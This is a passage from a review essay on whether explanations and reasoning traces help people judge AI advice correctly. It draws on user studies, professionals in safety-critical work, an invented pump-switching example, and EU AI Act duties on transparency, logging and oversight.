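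Mishra and colleagues also tested the effect of showing two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. They chose the listings so that the final advice was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no reason to trust the advice, but people followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed. Across all listings, showing the assessments raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but reduced overriding of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%.

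Showing an operator both supporting sets for the pump recommendation could have a similar effect. Seeing that the noise report agrees with the temperature and vibration readings gives the operator better evidence about P-101's bearing. But the operator could easily become more confident in the whole recommendation, even though both sets depend on the same untested assumption about P-102.

### Readers of reasoning traces

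A language model's written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but people read it much as they read a derivation, following the steps and deciding whether to accept the conclusion.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested readers who mostly could not solve the problem themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from a language model. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

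| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and about as many wrong ones. The researchers nevertheless conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. That conclusion better fits the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

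People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments both for and against the answer. Each figure comes from about 100 judgements, so the seven-point drop could easily be due to chance, but the idea is easy to try again. The pump software could try it by printing the strongest reason against the switch, such as P-102's inspection date, next to the recommendation.

Participants' sense of having understood was a poor guide to whether they had judged an answer correctly. They rated the full trace helpful for 56.5% of the answers and accepted 86.7% of those, but judged only 55.8% of them correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly.

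The layout of a trace can also affect how well people find mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning traces in six formats, with wrong calculations or false premises planted in some of them. With plain step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of the planted errors and reported an error in 7.7% of the sound traces. With the most popular format, which sets out a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1% and reported an error in 19.2% of the sound traces. Participants most often chose a format that splits the problem into smaller ones as the best for locating errors. They located 90.5% of errors with it, but it also had the highest false alarm rate, at 20.8%.

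Each person saw the same problem in all six formats, so some may have found an error by comparing versions, which an operator with one trace cannot do. The experiment still gives designers a reason to test displays with planted errors before choosing the one that users like best. A display that improves understanding still needs that test. In Felder, Miller and colleagues' *ReTrace* (2025), interactive diagrams helped 18 people understand a model's reasoning with less effort than the raw text, but the study did not measure how much they relied on its answers.

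### Errors and omissions in a trace

Wrong calculations and false premises are at least visible on the page. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared visible errors with omissions in an experiment with 800 online workers. Each worker saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's moral judgement with its reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact, altered the rest in one of three ways, and asked the workers whether the reasoning they saw contained an error.

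| Reasoning | Share of readers who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A necessary premise or step omitted | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction added | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail added | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Since 15.5% of readers reported an error in sound reasoning, some of the 39.4% who reported one in reasoning with omissions were probably also guessing or objecting to something else. Omissions raised the rate by 24 percentage points over sound reasoning, and contradictions raised it by 54. Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined the unaltered output of six models. Models that checked the same reasoning had similar trouble with omissions, so a second model may miss the same gaps as a human reader.

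Readers' trust correlated strongly with whether they agreed with the verdict (r = 0.82). Confident wording, such as "without doubt", made them less likely to notice errors but barely changed the trust they reported, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed this effect. A language model that changes "may stop" to "will certainly stop" misstates R2, and the confident wording could also make readers less likely to question the rest of the explanation.

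Moral judgements differ from engineering ones, and an engineer who knows the plant may notice more than an online worker would. But these readers had the picture and the description, which could help them notice a missing premise, while nothing on the pump operator's screen would reveal the oil tank.

### Evidence beside the explanation

Designers can also let people look at the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI fact-checking system. For each of eight claims, participants saw the system's verdict and its certainty, and could open the two documents behind the verdict. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. They had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and asking for more research.

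Participants named the documents as their most useful source in every condition, whether the system was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. People who trusted the system less tended to use the documents more. People who already doubted the system had more reason to check, so this doesn't establish that reading the documents lowers trust.

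Ease of access probably also mattered. Warren and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, where sources appeared as links, participants clicked on any of them only 22–28% of the time. The pump software could also show its evidence without links, with a week of temperature readings beside F1 and the last inspection report beside A1. Participants in the fact-checking study also tried to guess how reliable the sources were, although the researchers had removed the sources' names. Provenance would give an engineer that information directly.

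The decision people face also affects whether they use an explanation. In a pilot, Warren and colleagues asked participants whether each claim was true and set no time limit. Participants often focused on the documents and ignored the system's verdict and explanation, so the researchers changed the question. An operator with plenty of time might likewise inspect the pump without reading the trace.

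### The verifiability argument

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help in some experiments and not in others because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

In the main example, an AI system reports that there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Finding a path through a large maze can take a long search, but checking one takes only as long as following the line. Solutions to NP-complete problems can also be very slow to find but quick to check.

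Most explanations in the literature don't give the reader enough information to check the answer. If a system classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it, the reader still has to read the rest of the review to know whether the classification is right. Highlights can also mislead the reader, who sees nothing odd when the system is wrong for a plausible reason and may reject a correct answer when the system is right for a bad reason.

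In support, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments and judge whether each task's explanations let people verify the system's answer. In the five tasks where people could verify it, people using the system did better than either people or the system alone. This happened in three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the system's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

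In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. They therefore predicted in advance that an explanation would reduce overreliance (accepting wrong answers) when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone.

Researchers studied how explanations affect overreliance on AI in five maze studies with 731 people in total. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI system chose the right one 80% of the time. In the first study, some participants saw only the chosen exit, while others also saw a highlighted path. The path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 × 50). It made no difference in the easy 10 × 10 mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in the 25 × 25 mazes, where they had expected an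 improvement. Later studies found less overreliance when explanations were easier to check and when participants earned more for a correct answer.

This is good evidence that explanations can make people more careful, and that overreliance is partly a choice about effort. However, mistakes were easier to spot in this task than they usually are in explanations of wrong advice. Whenever the system was wrong, its highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path would see the mistake.

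Cohen and colleagues found a further case in which explanations helped, this time with logic questions from the American law school admission test. They assigned 80 people to four groups, and the AI system was right on six of ten questions:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
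| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With the language model's explanations, people accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. They also scored higher than the system's own 60%, but they left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

In their table, Fok and Weld classified the explanations from an earlier experiment on logical reasoning as not allowing verification. The new study's expert explanations come from that experiment, and they helped much less than the language model's. Whether people can verify an answer may depend on how the explanation is written as well as on the type of task. A logic question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a careful reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text.

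Explanations need not make people less critical. Mishra and colleagues describe an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues with 200 people, in which explanations based on influential inputs led people to adopt right advice more often without overriding wrong advice less often. The benefit seems to disappear when results are averaged over many experiments. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's answers didn't improve it further.

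### Checking a derivation

A derivation looks like a good candidate for verification, because each step names the rule and the facts it uses. How much a person can verify depends on the question they want to answer:

| Question about the pump recommendation | How to check | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Does each step follow? | Compare it with the rule, or run a second program | Seconds |
| Is P-101's bearing really hot? | Use a handheld thermometer | Minutes |
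| Does P-102 still serve E-4? | Compare the drawing with the pipes | Perhaps a day shift |
| Is switching better than reducing the load? | Compare the two options | Unknown, since no rule covers the second |
| Is anything important missing? | Ask people who know the plant | No natural end |

The pump and the maze differ on the last question. A maze shows every wall, so a proposed path to the exit is correct if it crosses none of them. The pump derivation leaves out the oil tank, so verifying the derivation does not verify the advice, though an operator who has checked the derivation may feel that it does.

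Fok and Weld also note that verification of a maze can be one-sided. A path that goes through a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. Similarly, a faulty vibration sensor would undermine R1's diagnosis, but P-101's bearing might still be degraded. An operator who finds a false premise therefore has reason to look further but cannot conclude from it that P-101 is healthy.

They propose a variation of the maze in which a person must identify the closest of three exits. A path drawn to one exit is no longer enough to verify the answer, because the person needs the shortest path to each of the three. The choice between switching pumps and reducing the load is similar. To verify that switching is better, an operator would need a derivation for each option and a way to compare them.

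Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning about effort and benefit helps explain why operators might check a temperature but not search for omissions. Suppose a wrong switch loses 600 minutes of production. If there is a 5% chance that a bad temperature reading has caused a wrong recommendation, a reliable five-minute check saves 0.05 × 600 = 30 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. Now suppose that 1% of recommendations are wrong because something is missing from the knowledge base, and that an hour of searching would find half of these omissions. The search saves only 0.01 × 0.5 × 600 = 3 minutes on average, so an operator who skips it is being sensible.

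If an engineer does the hour-long search only once and adds the findings to the knowledge base, each later recommendation saves an average of 3 minutes, which recovers the hour after 20 recommendations. Searching for omissions is therefore mainly a job for the people who write and review the rules. They can then give operators a specific assumption to check, such as A2, which states that no shared supply could disable both pumps.

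Fok and Weld also argue that for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. An explanation that doesn't report how the system reached its answer can still help someone confirm that answer. This suits an operator, but not an investigator or developer, who needs the original trace. Fok and Weld accept that explanations may be more useful for debugging and audits, which their argument doesn't cover.

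### Making people think first

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, designers can make it harder to skip them. "Cognitive forcing" means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think it through. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the practice began in fields such as medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a requirement to consider another diagnosis before accepting the first. In software, the designer might withhold the advice until the user has decided, or ask the user why the advice could be wrong.

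Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which such methods made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept right advice. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A site that chose its software by asking operators which version they trusted most could therefore easily choose one with which they perform worse.

In the invented case, a moderate loss of right decisions could still be worthwhile. Suppose the site kept the trace but made operators record their own decision first, and they then switched to right advice 35 times instead of 40 and rejected wrong advice 12 times instead of 10. Correct decisions would fall from 50 to 47, but the total cost would fall from 110 to 15 × 1 + 8 × 10 = 95. That is still higher than the cost of 80 without any trace, so the site would need a stronger effect to justify adding the trace.

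The effects of cognitive forcing vary between settings. Raees and Papangelis list it, along with second opinions, among the methods that improved appropriate reliance. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Asking people to think harder can help only if they have relevant knowledge, and an experienced operator is much more likely than a novice to know how the oil reaches the pumps.

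For the pump software, a specific question would probably be more useful than a general delay. Before a switch, the screen could display "What could disable both pumps?" An operator who knows about the oil tank might then think of it, even though the derivation omits it. The site should show the question only at changeovers prompted by a fault, because operators who have to answer it at every routine changeover may soon type "nothing" without thinking.

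## Evidence from professionals in safety-critical work

Most experiments on appropriate reliance have used novices. Professionals can compare advice with what they know about their own plant or aircraft, but they often have to decide quickly. Researchers have tested advice with explanations on nuclear operators, air traffic controllers and pilots, but most of the explanations did not trace the advice to encoded engineering knowledge.

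### Process and nuclear control rooms

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a simulator of a complete nuclear plant. In the first two, crews performed better with new displays that showed the activity of individual automatic components, including controllers and interlocks, which block or force an action when a condition holds. In the third, automation carried out whole procedures and showed its activity on separate screens, and the benefit did not recur.

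An interlock applies one of the simplest encoded rules in a plant, such as "if the pressure is above the limit, close the valve". The first two experiments therefore support showing operators simple rules as they take effect. The pump recommendation is more like the third case, because it chains several rules and ends in a procedure. However, the automation in these experiments acted by itself, so the results don't show how crews would respond to wrong advice.

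Research on military decision aids has also had mixed results. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) examines tests of a model that adds information about an automated agent in levels. More information improved performance in some tests but not others. Its effects on workload were mostly weak, and one experiment found no effect on situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next).

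In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested software that recommended actions during faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control failed and the operator had to adjust the flow of nitrogen into a tank by hand. The recommendations came from an influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network with possible actions and their values added. The diagram incorporated expert knowledge, and a learned model refined its recommendations. For comparison with the AI support, the researchers also designed an on-screen procedure that listed the steps for resolving each alarm.

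The software improved performance and reduced workload, but it also somewhat reduced situation awareness. The researchers link this loss to dependence on the software's guidance. Encoded knowledge produced part of the advice, but the experiment compared different kinds of support rather than the same advice with and without its reasons, so explanation may not have contributed to the improvement.

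Mietkiewicz and colleagues also describe a 2012 test of a rule-based aid designed to help nuclear plant operators find the right procedure for an abnormal situation. Graduate students played the operators. With the aid, they decided faster, made fewer errors and had a lower mental workload. But they probably lacked the experience to notice when a rule didn't suit a particular plant, and that experience is the main reason to show a trace to a professional.

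### Air traffic controllers

The European MAHALO project varied the advice air traffic controllers received and how much information they saw about it. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed results from 32 controllers in Italy and Sweden, who had about 19 years' experience on average. Each controller first manually resolved 36 conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to come too close to each other. Several weeks later, they supervised a program that proposed a new heading for one of the aircraft. They could accept the heading, adjust it or choose another solution.

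The advice imitated the individual controller, imitated the whole group, or came from a model trained to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes. There were also three displays:

- a line showing the proposed heading
- the line with a diagram of no-go zones
- the line and diagram with a text that included the distance the advice aimed to keep between the aircraft.

None of these was a derivation. The diagram and text described the proposed solution, not the steps by which a model had reached it.

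The choice of display did not significantly affect controllers' responses or workload overall. If anything, controllers responded less favourably when they saw more detail. Westin and colleagues suggest that the extra detail made it easier for them to compare the proposed distance with the one they preferred. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, controllers whose usual distance was close to the optimised advice typically kept the advised distance, while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles.

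These controllers seem to have used the explanations to apply their own standards, although acceptance rates alone might suggest that the explanations had failed. This is encouraging for traces, since a mechanic could use a displayed temperature limit in the same way. However, the researchers did not plant errors in the advice, and the two groups of controllers differed in their preferences rather than in whether they were right.

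Controllers also respond to the source of advice. In an earlier series of simulations with 14 controllers, Westin, Borst and Hilburn investigated why some had rejected their own previous solutions when they thought automation had produced them. If a controller has rejected a solution because they thought it came from a machine, a trace showing that the solution is good can't remove that distrust.

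*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 experts, most of them instructors, with 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm generated and improved possible routes over many rounds, then proposed the best one. A plain display showed only that route. A heat map also showed the other routes the algorithm had tried, with safe areas in green and unsafe areas in red. The heat map reflected the algorithm's actual search but contained no rules that a controller could dispute.

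With the heat map, participants' brain activity indicated a lower workload, and they were somewhat more willing to use the tool (p = 0.048). Their opinion of how much it would improve their work did not change significantly. In interviews, the experts favoured the plain display and worried that the heat map would hide important information. Participants considered it more useful for training and planning than for live control. Some, especially students, doubted their own solution when the software proposed a different one.

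### Pilots and a fact outside the software

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested what happens when pilots choosing a diversion airport get advice that omits something important. In one scenario, both the AI system and the company favoured Hanover. But Hanover was running out of capacity, and air traffic control would have said so to any pilot who asked.

Of the eight pilots without AI support, one chose Hanover without considering the traffic. In three other groups of eight, each with a different version of AI support, six, four and three pilots did so. The groups are small, and only the difference between six and one is unlikely to be due to chance. A one-sided Fisher's exact test, the kind the researchers used, gives p-values of about 0.02, 0.14 and 0.28 for the comparisons of these three groups with the unsupported group.

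Hanover's lack of capacity is much like the shared oil tank. The pilots could discover it with one radio call, but not by checking the displayed reasons more carefully. The experiment compared kinds of AI support, so it doesn't show whether a derivation would have made the pilots more or less likely to make that call.

### Fault diagnosis and maintenance

*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 30 people, divided into three groups whose AI agent had high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone diagnosed anomalies in one session with explanations and one without. Performance, which included both correct diagnoses and time taken, was better with explanations. Trust, situation awareness and confidence were also higher.

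The agent's accuracy affected participants' performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on their trust. This is a bad sign if the aim is justified trust, which should fall when a system is unreliable. But with only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust. The overall improvement could also have come from explanations helping people reject wrong diagnoses, or only from making them more willing to accept right ones.

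*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment, in which participants diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults. Basic explanations described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, while advanced ones gave numbers and detailed justifications. The advanced explanations were particularly helpful when the diagnosis was uncertain. For the pump, this suggests saving the longer explanation for mixed evidence, such as a report of noise but a normal temperature.

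Experts from the nuclear industry have tried VIPER, an explainable maintenance tool. According to *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, users can ask it about work orders, diagnoses, confidence levels and the data behind them. The user studies aimed to make staff readier to use such technology by building their trust in it, which is different from testing whether they would reject a wrong diagnosis.

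*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared conversational and graphical support in industrial tasks. It used a questionnaire to measure participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in future, but did not measure whether they accepted individual recommendations. It also cites earlier studies that link overreliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. Both conditions could apply to an operator who has a full derivation on the screen during an emergency.

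### Safety engineers and machine-written analyses

Safety engineers increasingly review failure analyses drafted by a language model. So far, researchers have mostly asked them to judge the drafts. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had ChatGPT 3.5 analyse six consumer products, including fire extinguishers and window blinds, and asked product safety professionals to rate the results. The model was better at suggesting possible failures and remedies than at the rest of the work. Its analyses contained errors and inconsistencies, and the professionals found its guidance too generic. The ratings are from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models. The study also did not test whether the professionals would have caught the errors in their daily work.

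A good AI draft could still make the review worse. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that engineers who start from an AI system's analysis tend to stay within its categories, spend their time checking it, and doubt any hazard it doesn't mention. For example, an analysis of a robot for elderly people might cover collisions and mechanical faults but miss how someone with dementia would behave around it. Managers may also shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes.

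Siddique's theory is that these effects multiply. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of the hazards and a model finds 50%, independently of each other. If they work separately and combine their lists, they find

1 − 0.30 × 0.50 = 85%.

Now suppose the engineer reads the model's list first, and the first three effects each leave 80% of the engineer's ability to find hazards. The engineer then finds 0.8³ × 70% ≈ 36%, and the combined list contains

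1 − 0.64 × 0.50 = 68%,

which is slightly less than the engineer would have found alone. The 80% figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60–70% of their effort on verification and the rest on independent exploration, but this is also an estimate. The theory does suggest a cheap precaution, which is for engineers to write their own list before opening the draft.

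The same could happen with a derivation. An engineer who begins with R0 to R4 has ten entries to check and may never ask what the two pumps have in common. The engineer would then check more thoroughly because of the trace, but search less thoroughly for omissions.

### A comparison from medicine

DHInsights describes an experiment in which people made diagnoses with an AI system's help. When the system was right, explanations from a language model improved participants' accuracy by 13.4%. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with these explanations and by 14.6% when participants saw only the answer. Participants often became more confident whether or not the system was right.

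If these figures are percentage points, explained advice improves average accuracy over no advice only when the system is right more than 21.1 / (21.1 + 13.4) ≈ 61% of the time. If a mistake caused by wrong advice does ten times as much harm as a correction does good, the threshold rises to about 94%. These thresholds apply only to that experiment, but the same calculation would work for the pump software if somebody measured the two effects there.

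The result probably applies best to fluent text that a language model writes around a recommendation, and less well to a trace, which gives engineers a specific reading or limit to compare with the plant. Engineers also see the same machines repeatedly, so they may recognise a wrong value where a clinician with a new patient could not. But recognising wrong values doesn't help if the trace omits the important fact, and the clinical figures don't separate false statements from omissions.

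In *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025), researchers argue that organisations should test the software and its users together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. In their scenario, inaccurate AI led to bad decisions.

### The missing experiment

None of the experiments above tested practising engineers on the same recommendations, some deliberately wrong, with and without a trace from rules or an ontology. Such a test may exist elsewhere. Gronewald and colleagues propose explanations based on knowledge graphs for building auditors, but leave to future work whether these help auditors document, contest and revise an assessment.

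Without this evidence, nobody can say how often a trace would help an engineer catch a wrong recommendation or lead the engineer to accept one. The maze studies and MAHALO give reason to expect engineers to catch some false premises in a trace, but there is much less reason to expect them to catch omissions.

An experiment could separate the two by planting different errors in the pump software:

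- a temperature reading that disagrees with a gauge on the pump
- a temperature limit that applied to the previous type of bearing
- an oil tank that both pumps share but no entry mentions.

In the experiment, some engineers would see only the recommendation and others would also see the trace. Both groups would receive a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations. They would also need access to the gauge, drawings and maintenance records, so that the experiment tests whether they can check the advice rather than how suspicious they are.

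Recruiting enough engineers is a serious obstacle. Suppose engineers accept 50% of wrong recommendations without a trace and 35% with one. Researchers would need about 170 judgements of wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each engineer judged four wrong recommendations, each group would need 43 engineers, and probably more because one person's judgements tend to be alike. Few plants employ that many engineers who know the same pumps. Researchers could use fewer people by having each engineer judge some cases with traces and different cases without them.

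### Two minutes, a week and an accident

An operator with two minutes to decide can do very little with the full pump trace. Reading all ten entries at ten seconds each would take 100 seconds, and the remaining 20 would be too short even for a check with a handheld thermometer. The operator could still look at P-102's inspection date and call a mechanic to ask whether anything is wrong with the pump or its oil. Like the pilots' call to air traffic control, that call could reveal something that is not in the software.

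Expertise matters most here because there is no time to learn how the plant works. An experienced operator may already know about the shared tank, while a new one may not think to ask. Cartocci and colleagues cite earlier work in which controllers found explanations most useful when they disagreed with the advice or had to document a decision. When they agreed, an explanation could just add to their workload. Opening the trace only after a disagreement would save time, but it would not help an operator who agrees with advice to make the wrong switch.

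The operator may also be able to gain time. If reducing the load on E-4 keeps it safe for another 20 minutes, a mechanic can inspect P-102 before anyone starts it. R0 to R4 don't include this option, so it cannot appear in the trace, but a different kind of display might show it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes GridOptions, a tool in an electricity grid operator's control room that presents evidence for and against several options instead of a single recommendation.

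A designer with a week can check every entry. Leyli-abadi and colleagues similarly note that air traffic planning staff have ample time to review automated recommendations up to seven days before the flights. The designer can compare F3 and F4 with the pipes, ask the pump's maker about the 90 °C limit, and run the rules on past failures. If the limit is wrong, the designer can correct it before an operator sees the recommendation.

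But even with a week, the designer may not look beyond the trace. Siddique estimates that verification would take 24 to 28 hours of a 40-hour review, leaving 12 to 16 for independent exploration. The designer could explore before reading any of the rules, by walking along the pipes and asking the maintenance staff what could disable both pumps. Someone who follows the oil pipe from P-101 to the tank will probably notice the other pipe leading to P-102. The designer could then use the trace to find which rule to change.

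After an accident, an investigator has evidence that neither of them had, because both pumps have failed and a laboratory can examine their bearings and oil. If it finds the same contamination in both, the investigator will look for a common source and find the tank. The stored trace can then confirm that the software had no entry for the tank when it recommended the switch, but the investigator discovers this omission through the damaged pumps rather than the trace.

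The trace can also rule out other explanations. If a test shows that the temperature sensor was accurate, the diagnosis of P-101 was probably right and the fault lay in the advice to use P-102. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish between the needs of operators, who have to be able to understand and predict automation, and those of plant owners and regulators, who have to be able to find out why it failed.

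An investigator who knows about the tank could easily judge the operator too harshly, because the connection between the pumps is obvious afterwards. The operator had two minutes and a screen that didn't show the connection. The trace records what the software used, but not what the operator read, believed or had time to check. The investigator needs a log of the screens and calls from that night to find that out, and also has to ask the operator.

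## Traceability as evidence for certifiers and regulators

A certifier decides whether a site may use the software, and so has to judge thousands of recommendations that nobody has seen yet, whereas an investigator studies one recommendation after it has gone wrong. The certifier needs to know how often the recommendations will be wrong, under which conditions, and how much harm the wrong ones will do.

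### What traces add to test results

Suppose the pump site runs the software on 3,000 past cases, and engineers who know how each case turned out judge 30 of the recommendations to be wrong. The certifier now knows that the software's error rate on those cases is 1%. The certifier could not have learned this from the traces, because the trace of a wrong recommendation can look just like the trace of a right one. Adams's bound could not replace this test either, because it only combines probabilities that somebody has already estimated.

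Once the engineers have marked the errors, the traces can help locate the cause. Suppose 100 of the 3,000 derivations applied R0 to a pump that nobody had inspected for a year, and 24 of the 30 errors are among them. The error rate is 24% in those cases and 6/2,900, or about 0.2%, in the rest. The certifier could approve the software on condition that it never treats a pump as available if nobody has inspected it for a year.

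Traces also show which rules the tests exercised. If R5, the noise rule, appears in only two of the 3,000 derivations, the tests provide almost no evidence about R5. But this count covers only rules that exist. If no test case includes pumps that share an oil tank, 3,000 good results provide little evidence about a site where pumps share one.

The consequences of an error have to come from the plant's hazard analysis. The pump derivation contains "E-4 may lose cooling" as a reason to switch, but R0 to R4 don't cover what happens if switching is a mistake. A needless changeover might lose a few minutes of production, while running both pumps on contaminated oil could leave E-4 with no cooling.

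### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them, partly because the supporting technical standards were late.

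Software built from rules may not count as AI under the Act. Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, but includes those that infer conclusions from encoded knowledge. A simple interlock is therefore excluded, while the pump software is probably included because its reasoner chains several rules. The amendment also lists "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types of AI that official assessors can be authorised to examine.

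The software's use determines whether it is high-risk. *Recital 55* covers safety components, meaning systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety, in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, and refers to draft guidelines for the general conditions.

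The amendment excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or performance optimisation. But a vendor could not avoid the rules just by calling the pump software "user assistance", because the amendment also includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The software is probably high-risk if E-4 cools equipment in a power station and its loss could injure people, but probably not if E-4 is in a dairy where the worst outcome is a spoiled batch.

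The dates differ by sector:

| Use as a safety component | How the high-risk requirements apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as lifts and pressure equipment, if they need third-party assessment | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through requirements that the Commission must add to the machinery regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
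| Civil aviation | Through new aviation rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account | Set by each aviation rule |

If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of a system before the relevant date, the rules also exempt later copies of the same model until the design changes significantly. Pump software first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

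### Duties on explanation, logging and oversight

*Article 13*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, which the article mentions as a particular concern for systems that give recommendations.

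A derivation could help an operator interpret a recommendation. It may do less to reduce automation bias, since several experiments found that explanations did not make people better at rejecting wrong advice. An operator who is aware of the bias can still accept a wrong recommendation.

*Article 12*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the article specifies what the logs must contain at a minimum, including the input data that led to a match and the people who verified it, but it has no such list for pump software. An entry such as "03:00, recommended P-102" records an event but would be of little use to an investigator.

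"Traceability" has a broad meaning here. The part of Recital 71 reproduced by SpringLex (2024) links it to information about how a system was developed and how it performs over its lifetime. According to the rest of the recital, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, records should include event logs and documents on matters such as algorithms, data, testing and known limitations.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. If a system is not trained on data, the Act's data quality rules apply only to the data used to test it. The makers of the pump software would therefore have to follow those rules for their test cases, but the rules do not cover where R1 came from.

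None of these articles requires a stored derivation, so a neural network with thorough tests, documents and logs could meet them. Perfect traces would not be enough for a rule-based adviser if nobody had measured its accuracy. *Article 86* of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, but it excludes critical infrastructure, so someone who lives near the power station could not use it to ask why the operators switched pumps.

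Companies that follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and that the others were still in development. Vendors therefore have no harmonised standard yet for how much a log should contain.

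### Aviation proposals and functional-safety documents

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed more detailed specifications, which it published on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the document as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. As a notice of proposed amendment, it invites comments and creates no duties.

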